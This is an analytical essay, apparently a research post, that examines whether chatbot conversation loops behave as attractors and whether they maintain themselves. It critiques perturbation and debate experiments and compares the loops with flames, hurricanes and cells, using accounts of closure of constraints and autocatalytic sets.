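Here $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and an endpoint of $B$. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence that a model's endpoints are separate from those of its nearest neighbour.

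That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two clouds always equals

$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ gives a score of at least 1 for any data, and two identical clouds would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Nemotron's nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints were on average closer to the centre of Nemotron's cloud than Nemotron's own endpoints were. Gemini Flash had the top score, but its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, had about twice its spread, so Gemini Flash would have scored about 3 even if the two clouds had shared a centre.

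Ko and Geiping also report a more informative measure, the silhouette score, which compares how close each endpoint is to its own group and to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is a weak separation but very unlikely to be chance, since randomly shuffled labels reached it less than once in a thousand tries. Grouping by topic gave −0.032. Ko and Geiping describe the end regions as specific to the model rather than to the topic, but they had already subtracted each topic's average, which removed most of what could make endpoints cluster by topic.

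If a model had one attractor for all topics, its 20 debates should also become more alike. Their spread shrank between the first and last turns for three models but grew for five. Subtracting the topic averages complicates this result too, because a debate that has completely left its topic still has that topic's average subtracted.

The controls are more convincing. The models still ended in different regions when both copies had neutral roles instead of arguing for and against. Selected debates ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated them with three random seeds, and a second embedding model gave broadly the same results. So each model does tend to end in its own part of the space, and this doesn't depend on the debating roles or on a single run.

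Pairing different models acts as a continuous disturbance. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 over five partners. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini, so it may not be generally easy to influence.

The uneven pull itself is well supported. In the debates between Claude Haiku and Nemotron, for example, Nemotron moved much further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward Nemotron. The two number rules described at the start settle at 2 and 8 on their own but alternate between 4 and 6 together, so each moves a third of the way toward the other's number. If one rule kept more of the number it received, it would move further than the other. The debates are consistent with this model, in which both participants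 affect how the conversation ends.

### Pushing a loop off course

Kaplanski ran the most direct test of whether loops return after a disturbance. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continued a text for 30 steps, and the harness appended each continuation to the text and kept only the last 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage taken from late in another run of the same kind, so that it looked as if it belonged. Kaplanski did 200 runs for each passage size. A program then sorted the states into 12 clusters by the embedding of their last 4,000 characters.

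Kaplanski also ran undisturbed twins with the same starting text and settings but different random draws. About 35% of the twin pairs ended in different clusters. So even without a disturbance, the start doesn't determine the ending, and a basin can only mean that some endings are more likely from a given start.

This also changes how to read the result that a disturbance of about 40 tokens, or 30 words, was enough to change the end state in half the runs. At 50 tokens, 51% of runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twin, but undisturbed twins differed from each other 35% of the time, so the increase was only 16 percentage points. At 400 tokens, 67% of runs ended in a different cluster, an increase of 32 points. The 40-token estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the experiment used only five families of opening.

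The content of the passage mattered a lot. In a smaller pilot, an off-topic paragraph changed the ending in only 22% to 26% of runs, whether it was 20 or 400 tokens long. That is no more than chance would produce, so these loops do seem to recover from off-topic text.

### Does the change last?

A run can end in a different cluster even if the passage didn't move it there, so Kaplanski also counted the runs that changed cluster when the passage was inserted and were still outside their original cluster at the end. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the insertion. By the end, 32 were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to a third one and 13 had returned. The lasting escape rate is 28% by these counts and about 36% in Kaplanski's summary, below half in both cases.

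Limited memory may have helped the loops recover, since the passage dropped out of the context before the end. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a harness that kept the full history, and extended it to longer passages:

| Passage length (tokens) | Changed cluster at insertion | Outside original cluster at end | Still in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
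| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

With full history, the share of runs that made a lasting escape passed half at around 400 tokens. Under the stricter measure, which requires a run to stay in the cluster it first moved to, the share passed half at about 1,500 tokens.

Whether memory caused the difference at 400 tokens is less clear. The 12,000-character limit had removed little or nothing by the moment of insertion, so about the same share of runs should have moved in both versions of the experiment. Instead, 35% changed cluster with limited memory and 68% with full history, probably because the program drew the cluster boundaries separately for each experiment. Among the runs that moved, similar shares ended outside their original cluster, 81% with limited memory and 78% with full history. Memory could still matter for longer passages, but Kaplanski tested those only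 with full history.

The high rates for long passages also call for some caution. A 1,500-token passage is about 6,000 characters long, so right after the insertion it fills all 4,000 characters that the program measures, and nearly every run counts as having moved. Some of those runs would have drifted to another cluster by step 30 anyway, and Kaplanski subtracts the twins' rate only from the simpler measure.

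Kaplanski continued the long-passage runs for another 50 steps. At step 30, by the stricter measure, 51% of runs stayed in their new cluster after 1,500 tokens, 31% after 2,000 and 40% after 3,000. Someone who stopped there might have proposed a special kind of attractor to explain the dip at 2,000 tokens. By step 80 the figures were 53%, 46% and 46%, and the remaining dip could easily be chance.

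### When the harness replaces the context

In loops that replace the context, an inserted passage becomes the entire next context, so inserting it is the same as starting a new run from a different text. Kaplanski's first results for these loops are therefore less dramatic than they looked, even though the passage changed the ending in 94% to 100% of runs, whatever it contained.

Kaplanski then showed the model the passage for one step but kept the model's own reply as the next context. The ending changed in only 12% to 32% of runs. In the append loops, the same procedure lowered the share of runs with a changed ending from 54% to 40% for an 80-token passage and from 70% to 36% for a 200-token one.

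The first results are still useful for testing whether loops converge from different starts. If all paraphrasing loops led to the same attractor, they would have reached it from the inserted passage too. Nearly all ended somewhere else, which fits the many separate cycles that Wang and colleagues found.

### How far the results carry over to chatbots

In Kaplanski's main loop, one model continues its own text. A smaller experiment is closer to a chatbot conversation because GPT-4o-mini played both a curious user and a helpful agent. An off-topic insertion of 5 tokens was followed by a different ending in 62% of runs, and longer insertions had no clearly larger effect. Much of that 62% may therefore be ordinary divergence between runs.

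These dialogues were also harder to predict. Kaplanski trained a simple classifier to predict a run's final cluster from its state at step 10, then tested it on kinds of opening it hadn't been trained on. It was right 73% of the time for continuations but only 34% for dialogues. The evidence for a fixed destination is therefore weakest for dialogues, the loop that most resembles two chatbots talking.

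All of these numbers depend on how Kaplanski measured them. With limited memory and 400 tokens, the stricter measure was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with 4, and 40% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. Using only the model's latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters raised it from 16% to 27%. An algorithm set to produce 12 clusters will produce 12 even from evenly spread data, so crossing a cluster boundary doesn't necessarily mean leaving a basin. Kaplanski presents the clusters as practical categories, not as proof of attractors inside the model. Nearly all the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, with a partial repeat on another OpenAI model.

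### Cycles, themes and price ratios

Among the patterns in text, exact cycles come closest to the strict definition. With a limited window and no randomness, every loop must end in an exact cycle, and Jones proved that a small model can have cycles that attract nearby states. Ordinary sampling makes these cycles metastable, though they may last far longer than anyone would run the program. "Grades are local." is a plausible example, but there is little evidence. The two copies reached that line in one uninterrupted conversation of 30 turns, so it isn't known whether they would have returned to it after an interruption, such as a question about cooking.

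The case for calling themes attractors is weaker. There is good evidence that conversations converge on Claude's bliss state, since so many openings led to it. But they may not settle there, because Bowman and Fish describe long conversations as moving on from the excited phase to near silence. In its self-play tests, Anthropic also didn't interrupt conversations that had reached bliss to see whether they would return to it. It is fair to describe a model's tendency to end up in a certain region as "attractor-like", but the evidence doesn't support calling the theme an attractor in the strict sense.

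The price ratio between the two booksellers does meet the strict definition. The pricing rules were deterministic, any positive prices led to the same alternation, and the alternation resumed as soon as bordeebook's program responded to profnath's price cut. It could last as long as both programs kept their rules. It ended when a seller apparently changed its rule, which altered $F$ rather than the state.

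## What makes a system self-maintaining?

The booksellers' price ratio was an attractor, but neither pricing program helped keep the other running. A system can return to a pattern without maintaining the conditions the pattern needs. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 °C after someone opens a window, but it doesn't repair its own sensor or generate its own electricity. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. It concludes that persistence and return to an attractor are not enough to make something an agent. The same reasoning applies to self-maintenance.

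Philosophers and theoretical biologists have developed their accounts of self-maintenance mostly by comparing organisms with simpler physical systems. The examples range from systems that do nothing to sustain themselves to cells that make most of their own parts, so they provide a scale for judging other candidates, including chatbot loops.

### Patterns that depend on a flow

Take a thin layer of fluid between two plates, with the lower plate warmer than the upper one. If the temperature difference is small, the fluid stays still and conducts the heat upward. Above a threshold, warm fluid rises in some places and cool fluid sinks in others, and the layer divides into a regular pattern called Bénard cells. The threshold depends on the Rayleigh number:

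$$Ra = \frac{g\,\alpha\,\Delta T\,d^3}{\nu\,\kappa}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference, $d$ is the depth of the layer, $g$ is gravity, $\alpha$ is how much the fluid expands when it warms, $\nu$ is its viscosity and $\kappa$ is how quickly heat spreads through it. Between rigid plates, the pattern appears once $Ra$ exceeds about 1,708. A 5 mm layer of water at room temperature needs a difference of about 1 °C, and a layer half as deep needs eight times that difference.

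The physical chemist Ilya Prigogine called patterns like this *dissipative structures*, because they last only while energy or matter flows through them. The flow in Bénard cells does not preserve the temperature difference. It carries heat upward faster than conduction would, so the temperatures would even out if the experimenter stopped heating the bottom plate and cooling the top one.

A candle flame also depends on a supply, but it helps to obtain it. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and more heat turns the liquid into the vapour that burns. The hot gases rise and pull in fresh air from below. According to *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014), the philosopher Mark Bickhard calls this *self-maintenance* because the flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. The flame still depends on wax, a wick and oxygen that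 it doesn't make, and on gravity, without which the hot gases wouldn't rise.

A hurricane has a similar feedback on a much larger scale:

1. Wind blowing over a warm sea replaces the moist air at the surface with drier air, so water evaporates faster.
2. The moist air spirals toward the low pressure at the centre of the storm and rises in a ring of cloud around the eye.
3. As the air rises it cools, and the water vapour condenses. This releases the heat that the water took from the sea when it evaporated.
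4. The heat makes the air near the centre less dense, so it weighs less and the pressure at the surface falls further.
5. The bigger pressure difference drives stronger winds, which increase evaporation again.

The winds don't grow without limit. In a simplified version of the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel's theory, the power a storm gains from the sea is proportional to its wind speed $V$, and the power it loses to friction at the surface is proportional to $V^3$:

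$$\text{net power} = aV - bV^3$$

The winds hold steady at $V = \sqrt{a/b}$. If $a/b = 2{,}500\ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2$, the steady speed is 50 m/s. A storm with 40 m/s winds gains more power than it loses and gets stronger, while one with 60 m/s winds gets weaker, so 50 m/s is an attractor.

The same equation gives a rough idea of what the feedback contributes. If evaporation stayed at the level that a 5 m/s breeze produces, the gain would be fixed at $12{,}500\,b$ and the winds would settle at about 23 m/s, below the threshold of about 33 m/s for a hurricane. Meteorologists disagree about how much growing storms depend on this feedback, so these numbers are only an illustration.

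The storm doesn't make the warm sea it needs. Over land, $a$ drops sharply and the winds die down. Even at sea, a hurricane stirs up colder water from below, which also lowers $a$. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) describes this as typical of dissipative structures, which tend to use up the differences in energy or material that drive them. A candle, for example, uses up the wax that fuels it.

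### What a cell adds

A cell takes in food and energy and uses them to make the parts that do its work. Its enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, help make the molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials together. Many of these parts are fragile, so a cell that stopped replacing them would eventually stop working. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, contrast the cell with a computer, whose components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

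A cell can also change what it does when conditions change. Bickhard calls this *recursive self-maintenance*, meaning that a system has more than one way to maintain itself and switches between them as needed. Bickhard's example is a bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar around it becomes more concentrated, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. A candle flame has no alternative to switch to, so when the wax runs low, it burns in the same way until it goes out.

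In *Biological Organization*, Bich argues that this kind of control helps keep a cell alive even in normal conditions. A cell doesn't have the space or energy to make all its proteins at once, and it makes its main energy-carrying molecule only when the level is low. In one common arrangement, the end product of a chain of reactions attaches to the enzyme at the start of the chain and inhibits it, so production slows once there is enough of the product.

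In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self" and "production", for the way living things make themselves. An autopoietic system, of which their smallest example was a cell, is a network of processes within a physical boundary that produces the components that keep the network going. It is open to matter and energy, but its organisation is closed, because each component comes from the activity of others.

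Montévil and Mossio think this idea of closure is too vague to distinguish a cell from other circular processes. In the water cycle, for example, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers run into the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds. Every stage comes from another stage, as in a cell, but the sun and the slope of the land keep the cycle going.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio address this by separating processes from constraints. A process changes or uses up materials, while a constraint channels the process and stays the same. A pipe that carries water from a pond to a tank is a constraint on the flow. More exactly, a structure $C$ is a constraint on a process that turns $A$ into $B$, at a time scale $\tau$, if it meets two conditions:

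- $C$ makes a difference to how the process produces $B$.
- The features of $C$ that make this difference stay the same through the process, at the scale $\tau$.

An enzyme meets both conditions on the scale of a single reaction. It makes the reaction run much faster, and though it changes briefly while it holds the reacting molecules, it returns to its original form when they leave. Over a longer time, the enzyme breaks down and the cell has to replace it. The same object can therefore be a constraint on one time scale and the product of a process on another.

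A constraint $C_1$ *depends* on a constraint $C_2$ if $C_2$ channels a process that produces or repairs the features that $C_1$ needs for its role. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes because ribosomes assemble proteins and stay intact while doing so. The dependence is *direct* if no later process contributes to those features.

A set of constraints is closed if each one depends directly on another in the set and helps to produce or maintain another. Montévil and Mossio usually use "closure" in a stricter sense, which also requires that the set cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, two unrelated cells would count as one system.

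A closed set of constraints can still depend on its surroundings. Montévil and Mossio give an abstract example with five constraints, in which $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ form a loop. $C_5$ helps produce a member of the loop but comes from outside, and $C_1$ depends on the loop but produces nothing for it. Only the loop forms the closed set, although it may not last without $C_5$.

### An enzyme and a membrane

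An imaginary cell with two constraints illustrates the definition. Small building blocks pass through its membrane and join into short chains that are too big to leave. The chains accumulate and, over several minutes, join to form an enzyme. The enzyme settles in the membrane, where it turns raw materials from outside into lipids, the fatty molecules that make up the membrane. Each lipid takes less than a second to make and is already in the membrane when finished.

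The enzyme is a constraint on lipid production because it speeds up the reaction and is unchanged afterwards. The membrane is a constraint on enzyme production because it keeps the chains from drifting apart and stays intact for the minutes an enzyme takes to form. The pair is closed because the membrane depends on the enzyme for new lipids and the enzyme depends on the membrane for its assembly.

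Now suppose finished enzymes drift in from outside. The membrane still depends on the enzyme, but the enzyme no longer depends on anything in the cell, so there is no closure. The membrane might last just as long as before, so you can't use how long a system survives to tell whether it is closed.

A closed system can also die out, because the definition doesn't include rates. Suppose an enzyme makes 2,000 lipids before it breaks down, and each lipid contributes on average to 0.001 new enzymes during its time in the membrane. Each enzyme then leads to two new ones, and the cell can grow while its supplies last. If enzymes break down four times as fast, each one makes 500 lipids and leads to only half a new enzyme. The two constraints still depend on each other, but each generation has fewer enzymes. The same arithmetic applies to threads of email replies.

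### Catalysts that come with the food

Before life began, simpler chemical systems may have produced their own catalysts. A catalyst, such as an enzyme, speeds up a reaction without being used up. The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that groups of molecules could catalyse one another's production, and called such a group an autocatalytic set. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later formalised the idea as the *RAF set* (reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated).

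The definition starts from a *food set*, the molecules that the environment supplies. A group of reactions is a RAF set if it meets two conditions:

- Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is either in the food set or a product of the group.
- The group can build everything its reactions use up, starting from the food set.

Suppose the food set contains $a$ and $b$, which can join in either order:

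$$a + b \to ab \quad (\text{catalyst } ba)$$

$$b + a \to ba \quad (\text{catalyst } ab)$$

These two reactions form a RAF set because both use only food molecules and each makes the catalyst for the other. Neither catalyst is present at the start, so one of the reactions must first happen slowly without its catalyst.

If we add a third food molecule, $c$, that catalyses $a + b \to ab$, that reaction is a RAF set by itself, even though its product doesn't help make more $c$. The environment supplies the catalyst as well as the materials, just as it supplied the finished enzymes in the imaginary cell. A RAF set therefore doesn't necessarily make its own catalysts, so we have to check where each one comes from.

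The pair $ab$ and $ba$ seems to meet the definition of closure of constraints, since each channels the production of the other without being changed by it. García-Valdecasas makes a similar objection to autopoiesis, using a cycle in which $A$ catalyses the production of $B$, $B$ that of $C$, and $C$ that of $A$. The cycle makes and renews its own components, and it fails to be autopoietic only because it lacks a boundary. Maturana and Varela excluded such cycles because the cycles' shape depends on a container that the reactions didn't make. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion somewhat arbitrary, since Varela also wrote that the process matters rather than the particular materials.

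García-Valdecasas is mainly interested in purpose and argues that a set of molecules has no self that could benefit from the reactions. But the example is also a problem for anyone who wants to use closure to distinguish living things from everything else. Mossio and Bich accept that a chemical network could in principle be closed. In 2014 they knew of no clear non-living examples outside theoretical and computer models. They expected any real one to be complex enough to be "at the edge" of biology, although in theory two catalysts are enough for closure.

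### Do flames and hurricanes maintain themselves?

Mossio and Bich say that flames and hurricanes are not closed, because they are not networks of constraints that produce one another. They consider it an open question whether such systems have a simpler form of self-determination, in which a pattern helps maintain a single constraint on itself.

Supporters of this idea include Bickhard and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo. Ruiz-Mirazo argues that at least one of the constraints that maintain a dissipative structure comes from the structure itself. Critics reply that external conditions are enough to explain the pattern. They argue that an attractor describes where the system ends up but doesn't cause anything, so an observer who says the pattern maintains itself is reading this into the system. Mossio and Bich note that they have defended the first view elsewhere, but add that even if it is right, external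 conditions still determine most of what a dissipative structure does.

Their discussion of the water cycle suggests a test, which is to ask what would happen if a system stopped affecting the condition in question. A river deepens the bed that directs its water, but the water cycle would exist even if the river had no effect on its bed. Bénard cells would also continue, because the experimenter maintains the temperature difference. A flame would go out almost at once if its heat stopped vaporising wax. A hurricane would probably weaken if its winds stopped increasing evaporation, though how much is uncertain.

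By this test, flames and hurricanes contribute to their own persistence, but Bénard cells don't. *Biological Organization* groups hurricanes with water cycles, as systems that don't produce their own components or determine the conditions of their existence. That grouping is reasonable if the question is whether the systems are closed, but it leaves out a difference in how much they affect their own supply.

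Another approach is to look for closed loops of processes without requiring constraints. In *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, Brown and Vittadello (2025) draw each process as a point, with an arrow from one process to another if the two interact directly and the second would not occur without the first. A system is closed in this sense if every process has an arrow coming in and an arrow going out.

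Any such system must contain a cycle. If you follow the arrows backward from any process, you always find another that enables it. Since the number of processes is finite, you eventually return to one you have already visited. In a candle, burning enables melting, melting enables the flow of wax up the wick, and that flow enables further burning.

Brown and Vittadello accept that candles, tornadoes, Bénard cells and the water cycle have closure of processes, but not necessarily closure of constraints. They don't claim that their method separates living systems from non-living ones. The method is useful for finding feedback, but a cycle in the graph doesn't show that the system makes the structures that channel its processes. The result can also change with the graph's level of detail. A graph that shows a candle as a single process, "burning", may leave out the cycle.

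Closure of constraints may have a similar problem. Bich notes in *Biological Organization* that Cusimano and Sterner doubt whether there is a single correct way to identify a system's constraints. In their view, whether a system counts as closed would depend on what the investigator is trying to explain.

The candle shows how hard it can be to decide whether a system maintains itself. In lectures on the candle, the chemist Michael Faraday explained that air rising past the flame cools the outside of the wax, so the wax melts in the middle and leaves a solid rim. The resulting cup holds the liquid wax around the wick and keeps its shape while any given drop travels to the flame, so it looks like a constraint that the flame helps to make. The air current looks like another constraint, since it shapes the cup, and the cup supplies the fuel that keeps the current going. Described this way, the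 candle seems to have two constraints that maintain each other.

Montévil and Mossio could reply that the current isn't a constraint, because it carries heat away from the wax. They say a constraint must not exchange matter or energy with the process it channels, even if another process makes up the loss. But someone could answer that the relevant constraint is the shape of the current, which stays the same while the air moves through it. Montévil and Mossio treat the heart similarly, counting its architecture as a constraint and the blood's motion as part of the process. Their definition rules out some descriptions of the candle, but it doesn't clearly rule out this one.

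The philosopher Justin Garson objects that organisational accounts include too much. *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (Rider, 2024) discusses one of his examples, a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak helps keep itself going, but it would be odd to call knocking people out its biological function. Garson also mentions panic disorder, in which each attack makes another more likely. In *Biological Organization*, Bich replies that panic disorder is a self-reinforcing behaviour that doesn't produce the constraints behind it. The same reply works for the leak, which produces neither the pipe nor the gas.

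Rider proposes treating closure as a general model instead of a definition that every case must fit. A general model leaves out details, and researchers add them back when they apply it to a particular system, such as tissue growing in a laboratory. This makes borderline cases less of a threat to the theory. It also means that calling a system "closed" is not very informative until someone has specified the processes, constraints and time scales.

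### What is supplied, what is made and what is repaired?

It is therefore more informative to ask what a candidate system's surroundings supply, what the system makes and what it repairs. The supply includes constraints as well as energy and materials. A candle flame needs a wick as much as wax, so listing only the fuel would make the flame look more independent than it is. The system's products are relevant only if it depends on them. For example, a flame makes both soot and wax vapour, but only the vapour keeps it burning.

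Repair is different from returning to an attractor, though the two are easy to confuse. A flame that flickers in a draught can return to its usual shape, but if the draught knocks off the end of the wick, the flame can't grow it back. A cell, by contrast, can replace a damaged enzyme because it still has the machinery that made the original.

| System | Supplied from outside | Makes for itself | Repairs |
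|---|---|---|---|
| Bénard cells | Fluid, plates, temperature difference | Nothing that maintains the difference | Nothing they depend on |
| Candle flame | Wax, wick, oxygen, gravity | Heat, wax vapour, a current of fresh air | The wax cup to some extent, but not the wick |
| Hurricane | Warm sea, moist air, the Earth's rotation | Stronger winds and more evaporation | Its circulation, while the sea stays warm |
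| Cell | Food, energy, suitable surroundings | Enzymes, membrane and most other parts | Many damaged parts, often by replacing them |

A system simpler than a cell could repair itself. García-Valdecasas describes a hypothetical system, proposed by Terrence Deacon, in which a set of molecules catalyse one another's production and also make a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell encloses the catalysts and stops the reactions before they use up all the raw material nearby. If the shell breaks open where there is more material, the reactions start again and build a new one. The surroundings supply all the material, but the system makes its own catalysts and container.

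## Do chatbot loops maintain the conditions they run on?

Like a candle or a cell, a loop between two chatbots stuck on "Grades are local." depends on many conditions, and it may produce some of them itself. Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint suggests asking whether each condition channels the writing of a turn, whether it stays the same while the model writes, and whether the loop produced it. They were writing about organisms and might not accept this extension to chatbots.

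| What the dialogue needs | Channels the writing? | Stays the same meanwhile? | Made by the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No, it powers the writing | No, the computer uses it up | No |
| Hardware | Yes | Yes | No, a manufacturer built it |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | No, they come from training |
| Sampling settings | Yes | Yes | No, the experimenter chose them |
| System prompts | Yes | Yes | No, the experimenter wrote them |
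| Harness | Yes, it decides what each model reads | Yes | No, a programmer wrote it |
| Demand for a reply | Yes, it starts each turn | Yes | No, it is part of the harness |
| Transcript | Yes | Yes, the new turn only adds to it | Yes, apart from the opening |

Most of these resemble the inclined plane that Mossio and Bich give as an example of an outside constraint. The plane directs a ball rolling down it, but the ball does nothing to make the plane.

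Only the transcript gets a yes to every question. The model reads it and writes a turn that depends on it, leaving the existing text unchanged. But a yes to the second question is much easier to get in software than in chemistry. An enzyme changes as it works and has to recover its original form, while a computer can read a file repeatedly without altering it. Almost anything a program reads would get a yes, so that answer means less for the transcript than for an enzyme.

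Other loops are similar. In the out-of-office exchange, the mail servers, addresses and reply rules come from outside the loop, and the two programs make only the messages. In the book loop, Amazon supplied the website and the sellers supplied the multipliers. The programs made the prices, including one of $2,198,177.95, and each price stayed fixed while the other seller's program used it to calculate a new one. If the transcript counts as a constraint that a loop makes for itself, each of these prices does too.

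### Can a transcript be closed?

The transcript can't achieve closure as a single constraint, because each constraint in a closed set has to depend on another one in the set. Its individual turns can't achieve closure either, because each turn depends only on earlier turns, so the earliest turn in any finite set depends on no other turn in the set.

Splitting the transcript by speaker works better. Suppose the harness keeps only recent text, so old lines drop out. Each copy's lines shape what the other copy writes, so the two groups of lines keep renewing each other. Montévil and Mossio allow this kind of grouping in biology, saying that a cell replaces individual enzymes but repairs its population of enzymes.

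They also say that a closed set must mix time scales. At least one constraint must take less time to produce than the process it guides, and at least one must take more. Two copies that write at the same speed don't meet this condition. But if A needs 2 seconds per turn and B needs 5, A's lines take 2 seconds to produce and guide a process that lasts 5, and the reverse is true of B's. Only the mismatched pair could therefore count as closed. Typing speed seems unlikely to determine whether a loop maintains itself, so the definition probably can't settle the question for text.

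### A flame or a Bénard cell?

The transcript is a more reasonable candidate for the simpler case that Mossio and Bich leave open, in which a pattern produces a single constraint and depends on it. Each "Grades are local." in the context makes another one more likely, and new copies replace those that drop out of memory. If the harness discarded every turn and always showed the opening message, the models would keep writing first replies and never lock in. So the repeated wording depends on what the loop writes, much as a flame depends on the wax it vaporises. Even on this reading, the loop would be far from an organism. Mossio and Bich say that the parts of such a structure have no functions, because they have no network of constraints to contribute to.

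The alternative is that the transcript is just a record the harness keeps. The transcript is the state $x$ introduced at the start, and under any repeated rule the current state determines or influences the next one. For example, halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again, but nobody would say that 2 maintains itself. Critics say that outside conditions are enough to explain the pattern in a dissipative structure, and this is true of a chatbot loop by construction. The weights, prompts, settings, harness, opening message and random draws together determine every later word.

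These two readings partly concern different things, the exchange and its wording. The harness keeps the exchange going by prompting for another turn even if the last one was blank, so the exchange is like a Bénard cell, which lasts as long as the experimenter heats the plate. The wording is more like a flame, whose heat keeps it burning, because the transcript keeps the wording going. This self-maintenance is weak, though, since it depends on the harness preserving every line.

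In the email loop, by contrast, each message triggers the next, but the wording never changes and doesn't depend on earlier messages. If the network loses one message, the exchange between Ana's and Ben's programs ends, just as a flame that goes out doesn't relight itself. In this respect, the simplest loop is more like a flame than a conversation between language models is.

### What counts as supplied?

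The RAF test comes from chemistry, so using it on a dialogue requires some translation. Let the writing of each turn be a reaction, and let the weights be the catalyst, since they make the writing possible and stay unchanged:

$$\text{opening} \to \text{turn 1} \quad (\text{catalyst: weights})$$

$$\text{opening} + \text{turn 1} \to \text{turn 2} \quad (\text{catalyst: weights})$$

If the food set contains the opening and the weights, the dialogue passes, because the food set contains a catalyst for every reaction and the models can build every turn from what it supplies. But an office printer also passes if paper, ink and the printer are all in the food set, and so does a model that writes one turn and stops. If we take the weights out of the food set, the same dialogue fails, because no turn produces weights.

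Mossio and Bich describe a stronger requirement, *catalytic closure*, in which a system produces all the catalysts it needs. The dialogue fails this because it doesn't produce the models' weights. One could instead treat the transcript as the catalyst and the weights as background, like the temperature in a chemistry experiment. Every turn after the first would then have a catalyst that the loop made, and the dialogue would nearly meet the requirement, although the weights would still come from outside the loop.

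A numerical measure has the same difficulty. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, propose a closure score:

$$\Phi = \frac{I(\text{inside now};\ \text{inside later})}{I(\text{outside now};\ \text{inside later}) + \epsilon}\,\left(1 - e^{-I(\text{inside now};\ \text{outside now})/\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The fraction compares how well the system's own past and its surroundings predict its future. The bracket lowers the score of isolated systems that only preserve their initial state.

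If the whole dialogue is the system, the weights, prompts and settings outside it never vary, so they share no information with the text. The bracket is then $1 - e^0 = 0$, and the score is zero no matter how closely the models repeat themselves. If instead one copy is the system and its partner is the environment, the score is close to 1. Across many conversations that have settled into repeating different lines, the copy's own last turn and its partner's predict its next turn equally well, so the fraction and the bracket are both close to 1. Hinrichs and colleagues intend the measure for physical systems and would probably reject both calculations. They give a population of self-copying computer programs a physical closure of zero.

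### Returning to a pattern is not repairing its conditions

If someone asks about cooking and the conversation returns to climbing grades, the loop has undone a change to its text, $x$. A repair would instead undo a change to the conditions that make up the rule $F$, such as the system prompt or the memory limit. Mossio and Bich similarly argue that regulating body temperature presupposes the system that regulates it.

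People have changed these conditions in several loops:

- When Claude Opus 4 could end its conversations, it usually did, and neither instance restored the obligation to reply.
- When Kaplanski limited the memory, inserted passages disappeared because the harness deleted them.
- When Anthropic used stronger prompts in Project Vend, the talk of eternal transcendence stopped.
- When newer Claude models replaced older ones, the bliss ending disappeared from Anthropic's test.

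The loops ended or changed, and none restored the conditions it had lost. Kaplanski's loops can return to their old subject after an interruption, but this doesn't count as restoration because the harness would have deleted the interruption whatever the model wrote.

A control experiment gives better evidence that a loop can return to its earlier pattern without the disturbance being deleted. In the full-history runs with passages of 1,500 tokens or more, over 70% made a lasting escape from their original cluster. When Kaplanski filled the passage with the same text repeated, only 54% to 58% did. Kaplanski suggests that repeated content gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. If so, these runs returned to their earlier pattern while the passage was still in the transcript, which means the models worked around the damage without repairing it.

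Chatbots' failure to repair the conditions their loop runs on is weak evidence about what language models would do if they could. In an ordinary harness, a turn can change only the transcript, so two chatbots can't rewrite their system prompts or lengthen their memory.

A fair test needs agents that can act on their surroundings, like Ash and Flux in the Discord relay. Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages, so one of its turns created a process that helped trigger later turns. This looks more like closure than anything in the table above. But the relay began with a researcher's instruction to keep responding, and the agents later stopped the jobs themselves. An experimenter could delete such a job halfway through a relay and see whether either agent set it up again. Some runs should omit the instruction to keep talking, because an agent that had been given it might restore the job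 only to comply.

Returning to a pattern is hardest to distinguish from repairing a constraint when the proposed constraint is the transcript, because the transcript is also the pattern. If someone erases half of the repeated lines and the models write them again, the models have restored both. Erasing the whole transcript is more informative, because the models would probably return to the same kind of theme but not to an invented detail such as "synchroil". A loop can rebuild only what its weights and prompts already favour, and it made neither of them, whereas a cell makes the machinery it uses for repairs.

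### Is the loop an agent?

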